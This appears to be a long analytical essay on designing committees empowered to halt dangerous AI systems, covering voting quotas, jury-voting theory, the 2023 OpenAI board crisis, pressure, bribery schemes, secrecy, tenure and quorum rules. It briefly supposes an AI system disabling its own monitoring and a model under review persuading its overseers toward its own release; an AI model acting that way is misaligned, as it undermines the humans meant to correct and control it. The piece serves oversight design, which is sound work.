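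The strength of the member's own evidence also matters. In the example, an alarm is eight times as likely to come from a dangerous system as from a safe one. To object alone at a ratio of 100, when four honest colleagues see nothing, a member would need evidence about 78 times as likely to come from a dangerous system. A log showing that the AI system disabled its own monitoring might well exceed that threshold, but a slightly odd benchmark score would not. In the voting model, every member has the same kind of weak yes-or-no evidence, so it is a poor guide for someone who has found something specific.

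### What talking first changes

All these calculations assume that members vote without talking to each other. In the example, a member who sees danger is the only one to see it 46% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one colleague sees it too, and the system should be halted at a ratio of 100. She could find out which is the case by asking her colleagues what they saw.

If all five members reported their readings truthfully before voting, they would know how many had seen danger and could all vote to halt whenever at least two had. The results would then match those of a quota of two, whatever quota the charter set.

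*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) used this possibility to answer Feddersen and Pesendorfer. Jurors can take a straw poll, learn roughly what everyone thinks and then vote on the combined evidence. If their standards of proof are similar enough, nobody gains by misleading the others in the poll. Coughlan found that honest voting is then an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other voting rule.

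Coughlan reached the same conclusion by adding mistrials to the model, without letting jurors communicate. When a jury disagrees, the court can try the defendant again, so a juror who refuses to join eleven votes to convict prevents a conviction but doesn't secure an acquittal. Her vote also matters when the other eleven want to acquit, because she can force a mistrial. She can no longer assume that her vote matters only when everyone else saw evidence of guilt, so she has more reason to vote according to the evidence she saw.

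A stop body's charter could create something similar by having a lone objection trigger further tests and a new vote. Suppose an unnecessary round of tests does a tenth as much harm as an unnecessary halt, and that the tests would reliably expose a real danger. For a member deciding whether to object, missing a real danger would then be 1,000 times as harmful as objecting needlessly, instead of 100 times, which is just enough to make objecting worthwhile. Members could thus be more likely to object alone if doing so led to tests instead of a halt. But the tests must have a real chance of changing the decision, or members will treat the new vote as a formality.

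In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) showed that once jurors can deliberate, a wide range of voting rules lead to the same set of possible outcomes. The published version (2007) excludes the two unanimity rules from this result, one requiring consensus to convict and the other consensus to acquit.

The proof relies on a point explained in the working paper *Deliberation and Voting Rules*: under any rule short of unanimity, if members expect everyone to vote the same way after the discussion, no one can change the result by voting differently. Nobody then has a reason to do so, and the vote can confirm whatever the group decided in discussion, whether the charter requires two votes or four.

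This result describes only what can happen. The same logic would let a committee approve every system unanimously, since no single member could prevent it by voting differently. Two committees with different quotas might have the same possible outcomes and still behave differently, because one habitually shares evidence and the other defers to its chair. The equivalence also fails when release requires a unanimous vote, which is exactly where a designer might want to rely on it, because one member can then always halt the system, whatever the group agreed.

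### When members want different things

Truthful discussion is easy to sustain when everyone has the same cost ratio. Suppose instead that release requires unanimity, and that the committee includes a company director with a ratio of 10 and a safety researcher with a ratio of 1,000. If all five members knew each other's readings, the researcher would want a halt when at least one member had seen danger, while the director would want one only when at least three had.

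Suppose the director has seen a sign of danger and is deciding whether to mention it. If anyone else saw one, the researcher will block the release anyway. Mentioning it changes the result only if nobody else saw one, and in that case the chance of danger is 0.1%, far below the director's threshold of 9%, so the director keeps quiet. The researcher can work this out and therefore no longer learns anything from the director's silence.

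Majority rule gives the researcher a reason to mislead instead. Suppose a body has three directors and two researchers, with these same ratios and a quota of three. The directors control the result and will halt a system if three members report danger. A researcher who has seen no sign of danger can change the outcome only when exactly two others have reported it. The chance that the system is dangerous is then 3.6%, well above the researcher's threshold of 0.1%, so the researcher has reason to report danger falsely.

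Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, proved that a unanimity rule can support full sharing of information only if all members have identical preferences and everyone knows it. Other rules can sometimes do so under weaker conditions. They also argue that full sharing requires members to be somewhat unsure what the others want, because a member who knows exactly how a colleague will use a piece of information can decide on that basis whether to share it.

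Abolishing declarations of interest because of that argument would be a mistake, since not knowing who profits from a launch is a worse problem for a committee than strategic silence. But the theorem weakens the case for requiring a unanimous vote to release a system when the body mixes company directors with outsiders. Such a body is the most likely to want a veto for its outsiders, and the veto gives the directors a reason to hold back what they know.

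The theory's prediction reverses when members can prove what they saw. Unanimity then encourages the fullest sharing, because if a member could show a document but doesn't, colleagues can infer that the member is hiding something. Most evidence about an AI system can be checked this way, since it consists of logs, test results and transcripts. If a named member is responsible for the incident logs, the others can ask to see them, and a vague answer will look suspicious. Assigning parts of the evidence to named members therefore makes concealment harder, as long as every member can see all of it.

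In *Deliberation and Voting*, Odora studies voters who agree on the right choice in some situations and disagree in others, and finds that truthful communication breaks down under every voting rule once the electorate is large enough. This is a reason to expect little candour from an assembly of hundreds, but it is little evidence about a committee of five or nine.

### Voting in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, using one jar of coloured balls to stand for guilt and another for innocence. Each person in a group of three or six privately drew a ball that matched the group's jar 70% of the time, and the group then voted on which jar it had. Some groups decided by majority and others needed unanimity to "convict". Some also took a straw poll first.

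Under unanimity, many people voted against the evidence of their own ball. In groups of three without a straw poll, 36% of those who had drawn an "innocent" ball voted to convict, compared with a predicted 31%. In groups of six, 48% did, compared with a predicted 65%. The share rose with group size, as the theory predicts, but by less than predicted.

The group results fit the theory less well. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. This is partly because unanimous verdicts are very sensitive to how often people vote against their evidence. If six people vote to convict at the predicted 65% rate after an "innocent" ball, and always after a "guilty" one, they convict 19% of innocent defendants. At the observed 48% rate, they convict about 7%. So a moderate amount of honest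 voting restored much of the protection that unanimity is supposed to give.

When Guarnaschelli and colleagues allowed a straw poll, most people truthfully reported the color of their ball and then followed the poll's result in the real vote.

In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) had groups of nine vote under simple majority, two-thirds or unanimity, with and without a free exchange of messages beforehand. Some groups had common interests and others had conflicting ones. Without discussion, the three rules produced clearly different results, in line with the theory. Discussion made the results much more alike and improved decisions under every rule. People sent their messages to the whole group, consistently revealed what they had seen, and usually chose what their messages had pointed to.

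*Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* reports an experiment in which group members knew that their preferences differed. The vast majority told the truth and mostly followed the majority of the announced signals. A more sophisticated minority lied consistently and used the decision rule that was best for them. The widespread honesty is encouraging for a stop body, but it fits less well with Austen-Smith and Feddersen's theory, which predicts trouble when interests conflict. One explanation is that most people don't work out when lying would benefit them.

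A small minority could still do real damage on a committee of five. Suppose the members report their readings and halt if at least two report danger. If one member always claims to have seen no danger, the rate of missed halts rises from 0.7% to 2.7%. Members of a stop body will probably be more sophisticated than the average experimental subject, and some will have much more at stake than a few dollars.

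### How real members are likely to reason

Few members of a stop body will calculate the odds of danger given that their vote decides. They don't know *d*, *f* or the starting chance of danger, whereas the people in the experiments knew how many balls of each colour were in the jars. Members may also care about more than the result, since someone who approves a dangerous model against their own judgment will feel responsible and may have to explain the vote to an investigation. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, reports that Feddersen later turned to models of ethically minded voters, who might well behave differently from the jurors in the 1998 model.

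But a member can make the argument informally, without algebra. She may notice something odd in the test results and think, "If this were serious, one of the other four would have caught it." Under a quota of one, that thought is most tempting to a member who believes her objection alone would cancel a launch. It is also hard to distinguish from ordinary deference, so we can't tell from the experiments how often experts on a committee would reason this way.

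The predicted 20% of suppressed objections is therefore best read as a sign of the direction of the error. The laboratory evidence suggests that real members would vote against their own readings less often than the theory predicts, and less often still after an open discussion. So if members share their evidence, the quota matters less than the tables imply. The laboratory evidence gives designers another reason to prefer a quota of two to a quota of one at a cost ratio of 100. With a quota of two, the charter can tell members to vote on what they see, and members who share that cost ratio have no reason to do otherwise.

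A company could use the exercise with files on past systems to check whether its members vote strategically. It would give them some files under a quota of one and comparable files under a quota of three, and have them write down what they saw in each file before voting on it. It would then compare the votes with the notes. If members who noted a danger approve more often under the quota of one, they are probably relying on someone else to object.

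## Members who change their vote under pressure

Even a member who votes honestly may withdraw a vote to halt under pressure from people outside the meeting. Investors can threaten to withdraw money, staff can threaten to leave, and a chief executive can decline to reappoint a critic. There is no public record of a body empowered to halt AI systems resisting or yielding to such pressure. The nearest case is the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. The board dismissed a person and did not halt a system, so the case is better evidence of how pressure builds than of how often a halt would survive it.

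### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six directors. Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and the technology policy researcher Helen Toner. The bylaws let a majority remove any director without warning, so removing Altman took four votes, which came from Sutskever and the three outsiders.

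In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the outside directors asked him for evidence, he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The board announced Altman's dismissal on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid. Toner later said the reason was a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). Altman rejects the charge, and told a jury in May 2026 that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

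Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, a major investor, had received almost no notice. It reportedly pressed for Altman's return, as did Thrive Capital, which was leading a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he offered to create an AI project for Altman, Brockman and any staff who left, to prevent OpenAI's collapse and the loss of Microsoft's investment (reported by California Insider). The offer made a walkout much less risky for the staff. By 20 November, 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Sutskever signed it too. Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

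Sutskever's reversal alone could not bring Altman back, because Altman and Brockman had left the board and the three outside directors still outnumbered Sutskever. They could have refused to reinstate Altman, but they also gave way. A fifth vote for removal at the start would probably not have made the decision hold, because every director faced the same threat at once.

It is debatable whether Sutskever defected in the sense used here, giving way under pressure without new evidence. He testified that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed, and Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, also attributed his reversal to that fear. Money is another possible motive. His stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), but he said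 in the deposition that he had not worried about losing it. He had apparently learned more about the consequences of the dismissal but nothing new about Altman's honesty.

Members may legitimately consider how much damage a halt would do, because that affects the ratio between the two kinds of error. But in this case the people who wanted the decision reversed could increase the damage themselves by threatening to leave. A body that reverses itself whenever people make that threat will face it again. Members should therefore estimate before they vote how much damage a halt would do if staff and investors fought it, and decide whether it would still be worthwhile.

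The people involved disagree about why the dismissal failed. McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also said that the board was meant to resist pressure from investors but depended on management to keep it informed. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and he had taken much of his evidence from one colleague, Mira Murati, without checking it with the people it concerned. Altman described the dismissal as "an incredible betrayal" that nearly destroyed years of work.

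Even the directors who voted together remember that weekend differently. Sutskever said the others were much more supportive than he was of a proposed merger with Anthropic. Toner denied this and also denied arranging the call with Anthropic, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

No court has settled the matter. Musk's lawsuit produced the testimony, but the jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late. A law firm's inquiry concluded in 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", without publishing a written report.

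The explanations are compatible, and poor preparation seems the most useful one for someone designing a stop body. The board gave staff and investors a one-line reason and could say little more when they asked. A stop body can write its reasons before it announces a halt, and have someone ready to explain them to employees the same day. It may also face less anger, since staff are probably less attached to one model than to their chief executive, and some may have raised the alarm themselves. But a halt can hold up revenue for months, which gives opponents more time to organise.

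### What defection does to the error rates

Let *w* be the chance that a member who favours a halt changes their vote under pressure before it is counted. The chance that a member detects a danger and still votes to halt is then *d*(1 − *w*). In the example committee, *d* is 0.8, so if *w* is 0.3, this chance falls to 0.56. Missed halts rise from 0.7% to 12% at a quota of two, and from 5.8% to 39% at a quota of three.

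Those figures apply if members give way independently of one another. The last column of the next table shows the results if pressure affects all members together, as it did at OpenAI, so that every member gives way in 30% of cases and nobody does in the other 70%.

| Quota | Missed halts, no pressure | 30% give way separately | 30% chance that all give way together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 1.6% | 30% |
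| 2 | 0.7% | 12% | 30% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 39% | 34% |
| 4 | 26% | 73% | 48% |
| 5 | 67% | 94% | 77% |

Each member is equally likely to give way in both columns. Under a low quota, common pressure causes far more missed halts than separate pressure, because a low quota protects people only if one or two members hold out when the rest give way. At three votes or more, separate pressure causes more missed halts, and the gap is wide at four and five because a few separate defections are enough to defeat a high quota. If everyone gives way together 30% of the time, no quota can push missed halts below 30%, and adding members doesn't help. With nine members and a quota of two, missed halts would be under 1% if members gave way separately and still 30% if they gave way together.

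Separate defections are a reason to lower the quota. At a cost ratio of 100, a 30% defection rate among halt voters raises the expected loss under a quota of two from 11 units to 65, compared with 37 under a quota of one. The two quotas perform about equally well when the defection rate is 20%. But protecting members works better than lowering the quota. If protection cut defection to 10%, the expected loss under a quota of two would be only 18 units, about half the lowest expected loss under a quota of one.

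To guard against pressure that affects every member at once, a designer has to look at what the members depend on. If five members all hold shares in one company, or work at universities that take its research money, a single threat can put them all at risk of losing something. Choosing members with different employers and sources of income makes it harder for one threat to reach them all, much as using separate sources of evidence makes it harder for one bad report to mislead them all.

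Nobody knows the defection rate on a real stop body, so the 30% figure is only an illustration. Pressure can also push members towards halting. If fear of angry staff or bad headlines turned one in ten votes to proceed into votes to halt, the rate of needless halts at a quota of two votes would rise from 8% to 24%.

### Paying only for the deciding vote

Ernesto Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007) shows that an outsider who can reward deciding votes differently from other votes may control a committee's decision at almost no cost.

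Suppose all five members think a system is dangerous, and each would need $10 million to accept its release. The quota is two. An outsider who wants the release promises each member who votes for it $11 million if that vote decides the result and $1,000 if it doesn't. The next table shows one member's position.

| Other members voting to halt | If she votes to halt | If she votes to release | Her gain from voting to release |
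|---|---|---|---|
| None | System goes ahead | System goes ahead | $1,000 |
| One | System is halted | System goes ahead | $1 million ($11 million minus her $10 million loss) |
| Two or more | System is halted | System is halted | $1,000 |

Each member earns more by voting to release, whatever the others do, so all five vote to release. None of their votes is the deciding one, because a single vote to halt would not have halted the system. The outsider pays $5,000 in total for a decision that costs the members $50 million. The members would all be better off if they refused together, but if two of them agreed to vote to halt, each would gain $1 million by breaking the agreement.

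A quota of one defeats this scheme. Any member could then halt the system, so if all five approve it, every vote is decisive and the outsider owes $55 million. This supports letting a single member halt a system, although in the example that rule also halts 41% of safe ones.

Threats are harder to defeat. Suppose a powerful investor makes it known that whoever casts the deciding vote for a halt will never work in the industry again. This can work even if one vote is enough for a halt. If every member believes the threat and approves the release, the investor doesn't have to punish anyone or spend anything, and outsiders see only a unanimous vote.

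The model leaves out conscience. Members who would be ashamed to approve a dangerous system, even when their vote makes no difference, must be paid for every such vote. If each would need $1 million to accept the shame, the price rises from $5,000 to more than $5 million. The outsider's promises must also be believable, which is difficult when they are illegal. Explicit offers to members of a reputable committee are therefore unlikely. Hints about consulting work, future board seats or reappointment are easier to make and to deny, and they work in the same way if members expect the deciding vote to attract most of the reward or blame.

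### Open and secret votes

An outsider who cannot learn how members voted cannot pay for the deciding vote, but can still pay for the result, for instance by promising members money if the release goes ahead. In the model, secrecy raises the cost of influence from $5,000 to $44 million, because with a quota of two the outsider needs four votes to release and would offer four members $11 million each.

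Secret ballots must also prevent members from proving how they voted. If a member can photograph a ballot or show an investor a signed sheet, people can again buy votes. Publishing the count can also reveal how members voted. A count of five to nil reveals everyone's vote, and if a committee of five splits four to one, outsiders who know the members will often guess correctly who dissented.

Central banks differ in how much they disclose about members' votes. The Federal Reserve names the members of its rate committee who dissent. The European Central Bank doesn't publish individual votes on interest rates, partly because the heads of national central banks could face pressure at home to vote for their own country's interests. Members of a body that can halt an AI system could face similar pressure if they have ties to the developer.

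The best evidence on openness concerns discussions, not votes. Meade and Stasavage found that Fed rate-setters voiced less disagreement after they learned in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings still existed and the Fed agreed to publish them after a delay. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, analysed the same change with software that sorts speech by topic. They found signs of greater conformity among less experienced members, but also of better preparation. Their measure of members' influence on later discussion suggested that the benefit outweighed the harm.

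These studies therefore don't show that openness is bad for a committee. They are also weak evidence about bribes and threats, because Fed votes were public before and after 1993, and few outsiders can offer a rate-setter nearly as much as a frontier developer could offer a safety expert.

Gilat Levy's *Decision Making in Committees* (2007) shows that the effect of secrecy can depend on the voting rule. In Levy's model, members want outsiders to think them competent. When votes are secret, they lean towards the outcome that the voting rule makes easier to reach, so a committee that needs a large majority to pass a reform votes against reforms more often. By the same logic, secrecy would probably make halts rarer still if four of five members had to agree, but not if only one or two did. This gives a designer who wants secret votes another reason to keep the quota low.

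Openness also has advantages, because members may be braver if they know the public will read their votes, and a public forecast makes a later change of mind visible. When Christiano joined OpenAI's committee in September 2026, he published an estimate of a 4% risk of losing control of AI within a year. By November his estimate was about 10%. If it had dropped to 1% the week before a launch, people would have asked why.

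On balance, a stop body inside a company should keep its votes secret from management and investors, and publish the decision with its reasons but not the count. An outside auditor or a state attorney general should hold the named record under seal, and can then check whether the body applied its quota and whether members switched sides without explanation. Dissents can go into the record unsigned. If the record is eventually made public, this should happen well after the members' terms end, though an outsider willing to wait could still promise a member a reward once the votes are published.

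Secret votes wouldn't have helped OpenAI's board in November 2023, because a secret ballot can't hide who voted for a decision that requires every available vote. The board had only six directors, two of them were the targets, and dismissing Sam Altman needed the votes of all four others.

### Terms, removal and pay

A member who must soon ask for reappointment is easy to influence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has one-year terms, and leadership decides who returns. A stop body would do better with long, nonrenewable terms that end in different years. Suppose a body has five members, all willing to halt, and any two can order a halt. A chief executive who controls appointments and wants to prevent any halt would have to replace four of them. That would take at most a year with one-year terms, and about four years with five-year terms if one ends each year.

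Long terms give members little protection if someone can dismiss them early. The usual safeguard is to allow removal only for cause, such as neglect of duty or serious misconduct, and not for an unpopular vote. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the US Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from the president in this way.

The Supreme Court has since narrowed *Humphrey's Executor*. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it held that Congress could not protect the single director of a powerful consumer agency from dismissal without cause. In May 2025 it allowed President Trump to remove members of two boards, one for labour disputes and one for federal employees' appeals, while their lawsuits continued. An appeals court upheld both dismissals that December. The justices suggested that the Federal Reserve was a special case. They also allowed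 the removal of Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission member, while they considered whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. Given the direction of these rulings, a designer should not rely on a for-cause clause to keep a new federal stop body independent.

Even where a clause that allows removal only for cause is valid, someone has to define "cause" and decide whether it exists. President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in August 2025, citing allegations of mortgage fraud that she denied. The courts kept Cook in office while the case proceeded. A charter should therefore list the grounds for removal, give the decision to someone other than the person seeking it, and let the member keep voting until the decision is made.

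The American rulings concern the president's power over federal officials, so they don't prevent a company or a nonprofit from protecting members in its bylaws or by contract. That protection has to cover the committee seat as well as the board seat, because a board can often remove a director from a committee without removing them from the board.

OpenAI's current arrangements give its committee some protection. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, but shareholders can also dismiss them by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Shareholders could therefore punish a committee member who also sits on the company board, but they have no such power over Kolter or Christiano, who sit only on the nonprofit's board. The most practical argument for keeping a stop body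 separate from the company board is that investors then can't punish its members by dismissing them as company directors.

Members who are formally separate from a company can still have business ties to it. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* points out that the company board itself judges whether its directors are independent. It also cites research by two watchdog groups that lists D'Angelo, who also sits on the safety committee, among three directors whose businesses buy from OpenAI or could benefit from its sales. This doesn't show that he would vote differently because of those ties. He voted to remove Altman in 2023, which suggests some willingness to oppose management.

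Members' pay should be a fixed sum that doesn't depend on releases or the share price. Shares reward members for the result of a vote, so keeping individual votes secret doesn't remove the incentive. OpenAI's nonprofit has a similar financial interest, because it receives extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. The nonprofit would spend the money on charity, so members don't profit personally, but a member who expects it to fund medical research may find a delay harder to support.

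Generous pay can make members easier to pressure if they fear losing it, so it works best with a fixed term and continued payment after any improper removal. Banning members from working for the developer or its main investors for a few years after they leave would make it harder to influence them with promises of future jobs, but it would also put off some good candidates, who are already scarce.

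Members also need an indemnity, meaning a promise to cover their legal costs and any damages from decisions made in good faith. According to Fortune, Toner said an OpenAI lawyer tried to pressure her into reversing the dismissal. A director without independent advice could easily give in to a warning about personal liability. Members may also depend on the company to pay their legal costs. Sutskever said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, since he could not think who else would be. An indemnity fund outside the company's control that let each member choose a lawyer would keep dissenters from depending on the company they had opposed.

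### Pressure from staff in 2026

In 2023 almost all of OpenAI's employees opposed its board. By 2026 many employees of frontier companies wanted more caution. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories from those companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but does not call for an immediate slowdown. It says that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed. One signatory was Jakub Pachocki, who resigned from OpenAI in support of Altman in 2023 and later became its chief scientist.

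Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three former OpenAI researchers, write in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. These employees supported tools to slow the whole industry, but they might not accept a delay to their own company's product, so their signatures don't show how the workforce would react to a halt. Still, their support suggests that a committee that halted a model for clear reasons might find allies inside the company, unlike the 2023 board.

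Those allies can be vulnerable too. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Chan (2026) noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI gave no more specific account of the violations. Balesni said he believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

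In their open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, Korbak and his fellow researchers deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the norms of their jobs. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit investigating the Hugging Face breach, and said OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang, who had access to an executive's email for recruiting, said she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

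The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their version. A company also needs to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. But whatever the true reason was, employees may become more cautious because they have to guess what could get them dismissed. Korbak and colleagues say this is already happening among their former coworkers.

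Staff's fear of dismissal matters to a stop body even if its own members are secure in their posts. Members learn about many dangers from staff, so if staff keep quiet, every member misses the same danger. Suppose this fear hides one dangerous system in twenty from the whole committee. With five members and a quota of two, the share of dangerous systems the committee fails to halt then rises from 0.7% to 5.6%. Misleading company reports would cause the same increase if they hid dangerous systems at that rate.

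One remedy is to give safety staff a direct channel to the committee, with a written rule about what they may share through it and with outside testers. The company could also be required to notify the committee before dismissing anyone who has given the committee evidence, and to let that person speak to its members. A veto over dismissals would go too far, because it would protect someone who really had leaked secrets. Notice would at least let the committee hear what the person knows before they lose access to their files.

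### Persuasion by AI systems

AI systems may also put pressure on members. A system can answer every objection immediately and keep arguing indefinitely, so it might wear down a member who would hold out against colleagues. It is unclear how easily a system could persuade an expert who has read a technical file, and experts may be harder to persuade on a subject they know well.

A stop body could face such persuasion without anyone planning it. The company's staff may use their best model to draft the case for release, and a member may ask the same model to summarise a thousand pages of test results. If that model is the one under review, its output would influence the decision on its own release. If all five members use it, they will also read similar arguments, so any effect is likely to be common to all of them. A low quota protects least against this kind of shared pressure.

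Members should not consult the system under review about its own release or rely on its summaries. They can read transcripts of its tests and search the file with a different developer's model, although models from different developers share some errors. The company should disclose which parts of its submission an AI system wrote. If all five members' written estimates of danger fall sharply after they read the company's case, and nobody can name a fact that changed their mind, the chair should postpone the vote and ask the outside testers to respond to the company's argument.

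## Absences, ties, deadlines and restarts

A committee can fail to decide even if its members resist every kind of pressure, because too few attend or they split evenly. Unlike a deadlocked jury, a stop body cannot leave the question to a retrial, so the default outcome applies.

Suppose a committee of four decides by majority and splits two to two. A tied motion fails, so the model launches if the committee has to vote to halt it, and is held back if the committee has to vote to approve it. With the error rates of the earlier example (*d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1) and no change in how members vote, requiring approval instead of a vote to halt lowers the share of dangerous systems missed from 18% to 2.7% and raises the share of safe systems needlessly halted from 0.4% to 5.2%. If missing a dangerous system counts as 100 times as bad as a needless halt, the expected loss per 100 systems falls from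 91 units to 19.

### What silence means in existing law

American drug trials can start without the regulator's explicit approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), a company may start testing a drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives its application, unless the agency orders a hold. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for companies that want to test certain AI systems in real-world conditions. According to *Article 60*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, the test counts as approved if the national authority does not answer within 30 days, except in countries whose law does not allow tacit approval.

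An authority's decision to stop something usually stays in force if nobody objects. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, one national authority can take an AI system off its own market if the operator fails to correct a breach. The measure counts as justified if neither the Commission nor any other national authority objects within three months.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would work the same way. The Homeland Security secretary could order a company to shut down a system after a serious incident. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force, and five days without an answer would count as a refusal. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu was still trying in late November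 to get the shutdown powers through Congress before the session ended.

A rule that treats a regulator's silence as approval protects applicants from delay, but it makes the public bear the risk when the regulator is short of staff. For the release of a frontier model, silence should block the release, because a developer can still launch after a delay but often can't undo a launch. The case for stopping by default is weaker when people already depend on a product. It seems better to leave that product running until enough members vote to withdraw it, provided that somebody can suspend it in an emergency.

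### Quorum and ties on a committee of four

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a committee of directors by default needs a majority of its serving members for a quorum and decides by a majority of those present. On a committee of four, the size of OpenAI's safety committee until September 2026, three members make a quorum and two of them can decide. A corporation's own documents can change the quorum, though not to less than a third of the members, and a nonprofit like the OpenAI Foundation has more freedom to write its own rules.

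The next table applies the default to a motion to halt, using the example error rates.

| Members serving | Members present | Votes needed to halt | Missed halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 18% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 2 | No quorum | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 36% |

An even number of voters makes a halt harder to pass, because a majority of four is three votes, or three-quarters of those present. If three members of a four-person committee are attending, a fourth who favours a halt adds nothing by turning up, since the motion needs two of the other three votes either way. A fourth who opposes the halt makes it harder to pass by turning up, because the other three must then be unanimous.

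Two opponents on a committee of four can also block a halt by both staying away, which leaves no quorum. They can't do this on a committee of five, because the three remaining members still form a quorum.

A recusal can have the same effect as a vote against the motion. If one of four members present has a conflict of interest and leaves the meeting, two of the remaining three can carry the motion. If that member stays without voting, the statute, read literally, still counts four as present, so all three of the others must agree. The charter should require recused members to leave.

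A vacancy does less damage, because a committee's quorum depends on the members then serving. If one of four seats is empty, two of the remaining three members make a quorum. A full board's default quorum is based on all its seats, including empty ones. In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the only director left on a three-seat board could not validly act alone. Similarly, the National Labor Relations Board had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025 after President Trump dismissed a member that January. Someone who wants to disable a stop body with a fixed quorum may only have to leave its seats empty.

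The next table adds absences. It assumes that each member misses one meeting in five, independently of the others, and that a meeting without a quorum decides nothing.

| Committee | Missed halts, silence means go | Needless halts, silence means go | Missed halts, silence means stop | Needless halts, silence means stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four members, all attend | 18% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
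| Four members, some absent | 30% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 21% |
| Five members, all attend | 5.8% | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Five members, some absent | 17% | 1.0% | 5.1% | 8.8% |

When all five members attend and vote, there are no ties and the default makes no difference, but in the other rows it matters a great deal. The committee of four lacks a quorum 18% of the time, so if the system keeps running by default, even a quota of one couldn't bring missed halts below 18%. Making a halt the default reduces them to 5.4%. Most of the extra needless halts happen because a meeting lacked a quorum. These should last only until the committee can meet again, so the 21% figure makes the problem look worse than it is.

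Delaware's wording also affects how a designer can write a low quota. The statute allows a corporation to require more than a majority of the members present but doesn't mention requiring fewer. A clause letting two directors out of five order a halt against the other three may therefore be invalid for an ordinary company committee. A clause requiring four approvals for a release fits the statute and also lets two directors stop the release. Under this clause, not voting counts against release. But at least four members would have to attend, and at the same rate of absence, 26% of meetings would fall short.

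The obvious remedy for absences is to name alternates, and the statute lets a board choose directors who can replace an absent or disqualified member. It is less clear whether alternates count towards the number "then serving", a question that the National Law Review's *Are Alternate Committee Members "Then Serving"?* raises. If they do, adding two alternates to a committee of four would raise the quorum from three to four. To avoid this ambiguity, the charter should state the quorum as a number.

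### How fast a halt has to be

OpenAI has published several figures for how quickly its staff are supposed to act, and one incident shows how quickly they did.

| Interval | Time |
|---|---|
| Concerning activity surfaces to alert (target) | Within 30 minutes |
| Alert to pause, unless staff establish a false alarm (rule) | 30 minutes |
| Alert to acknowledgement by staff, 20 September 2026 | 3 minutes |
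| Alert to stop by hand, 20 September 2026 | About 2.5 hours |
| Decision to stop to end of model output (November 2026) | Within 35 seconds |

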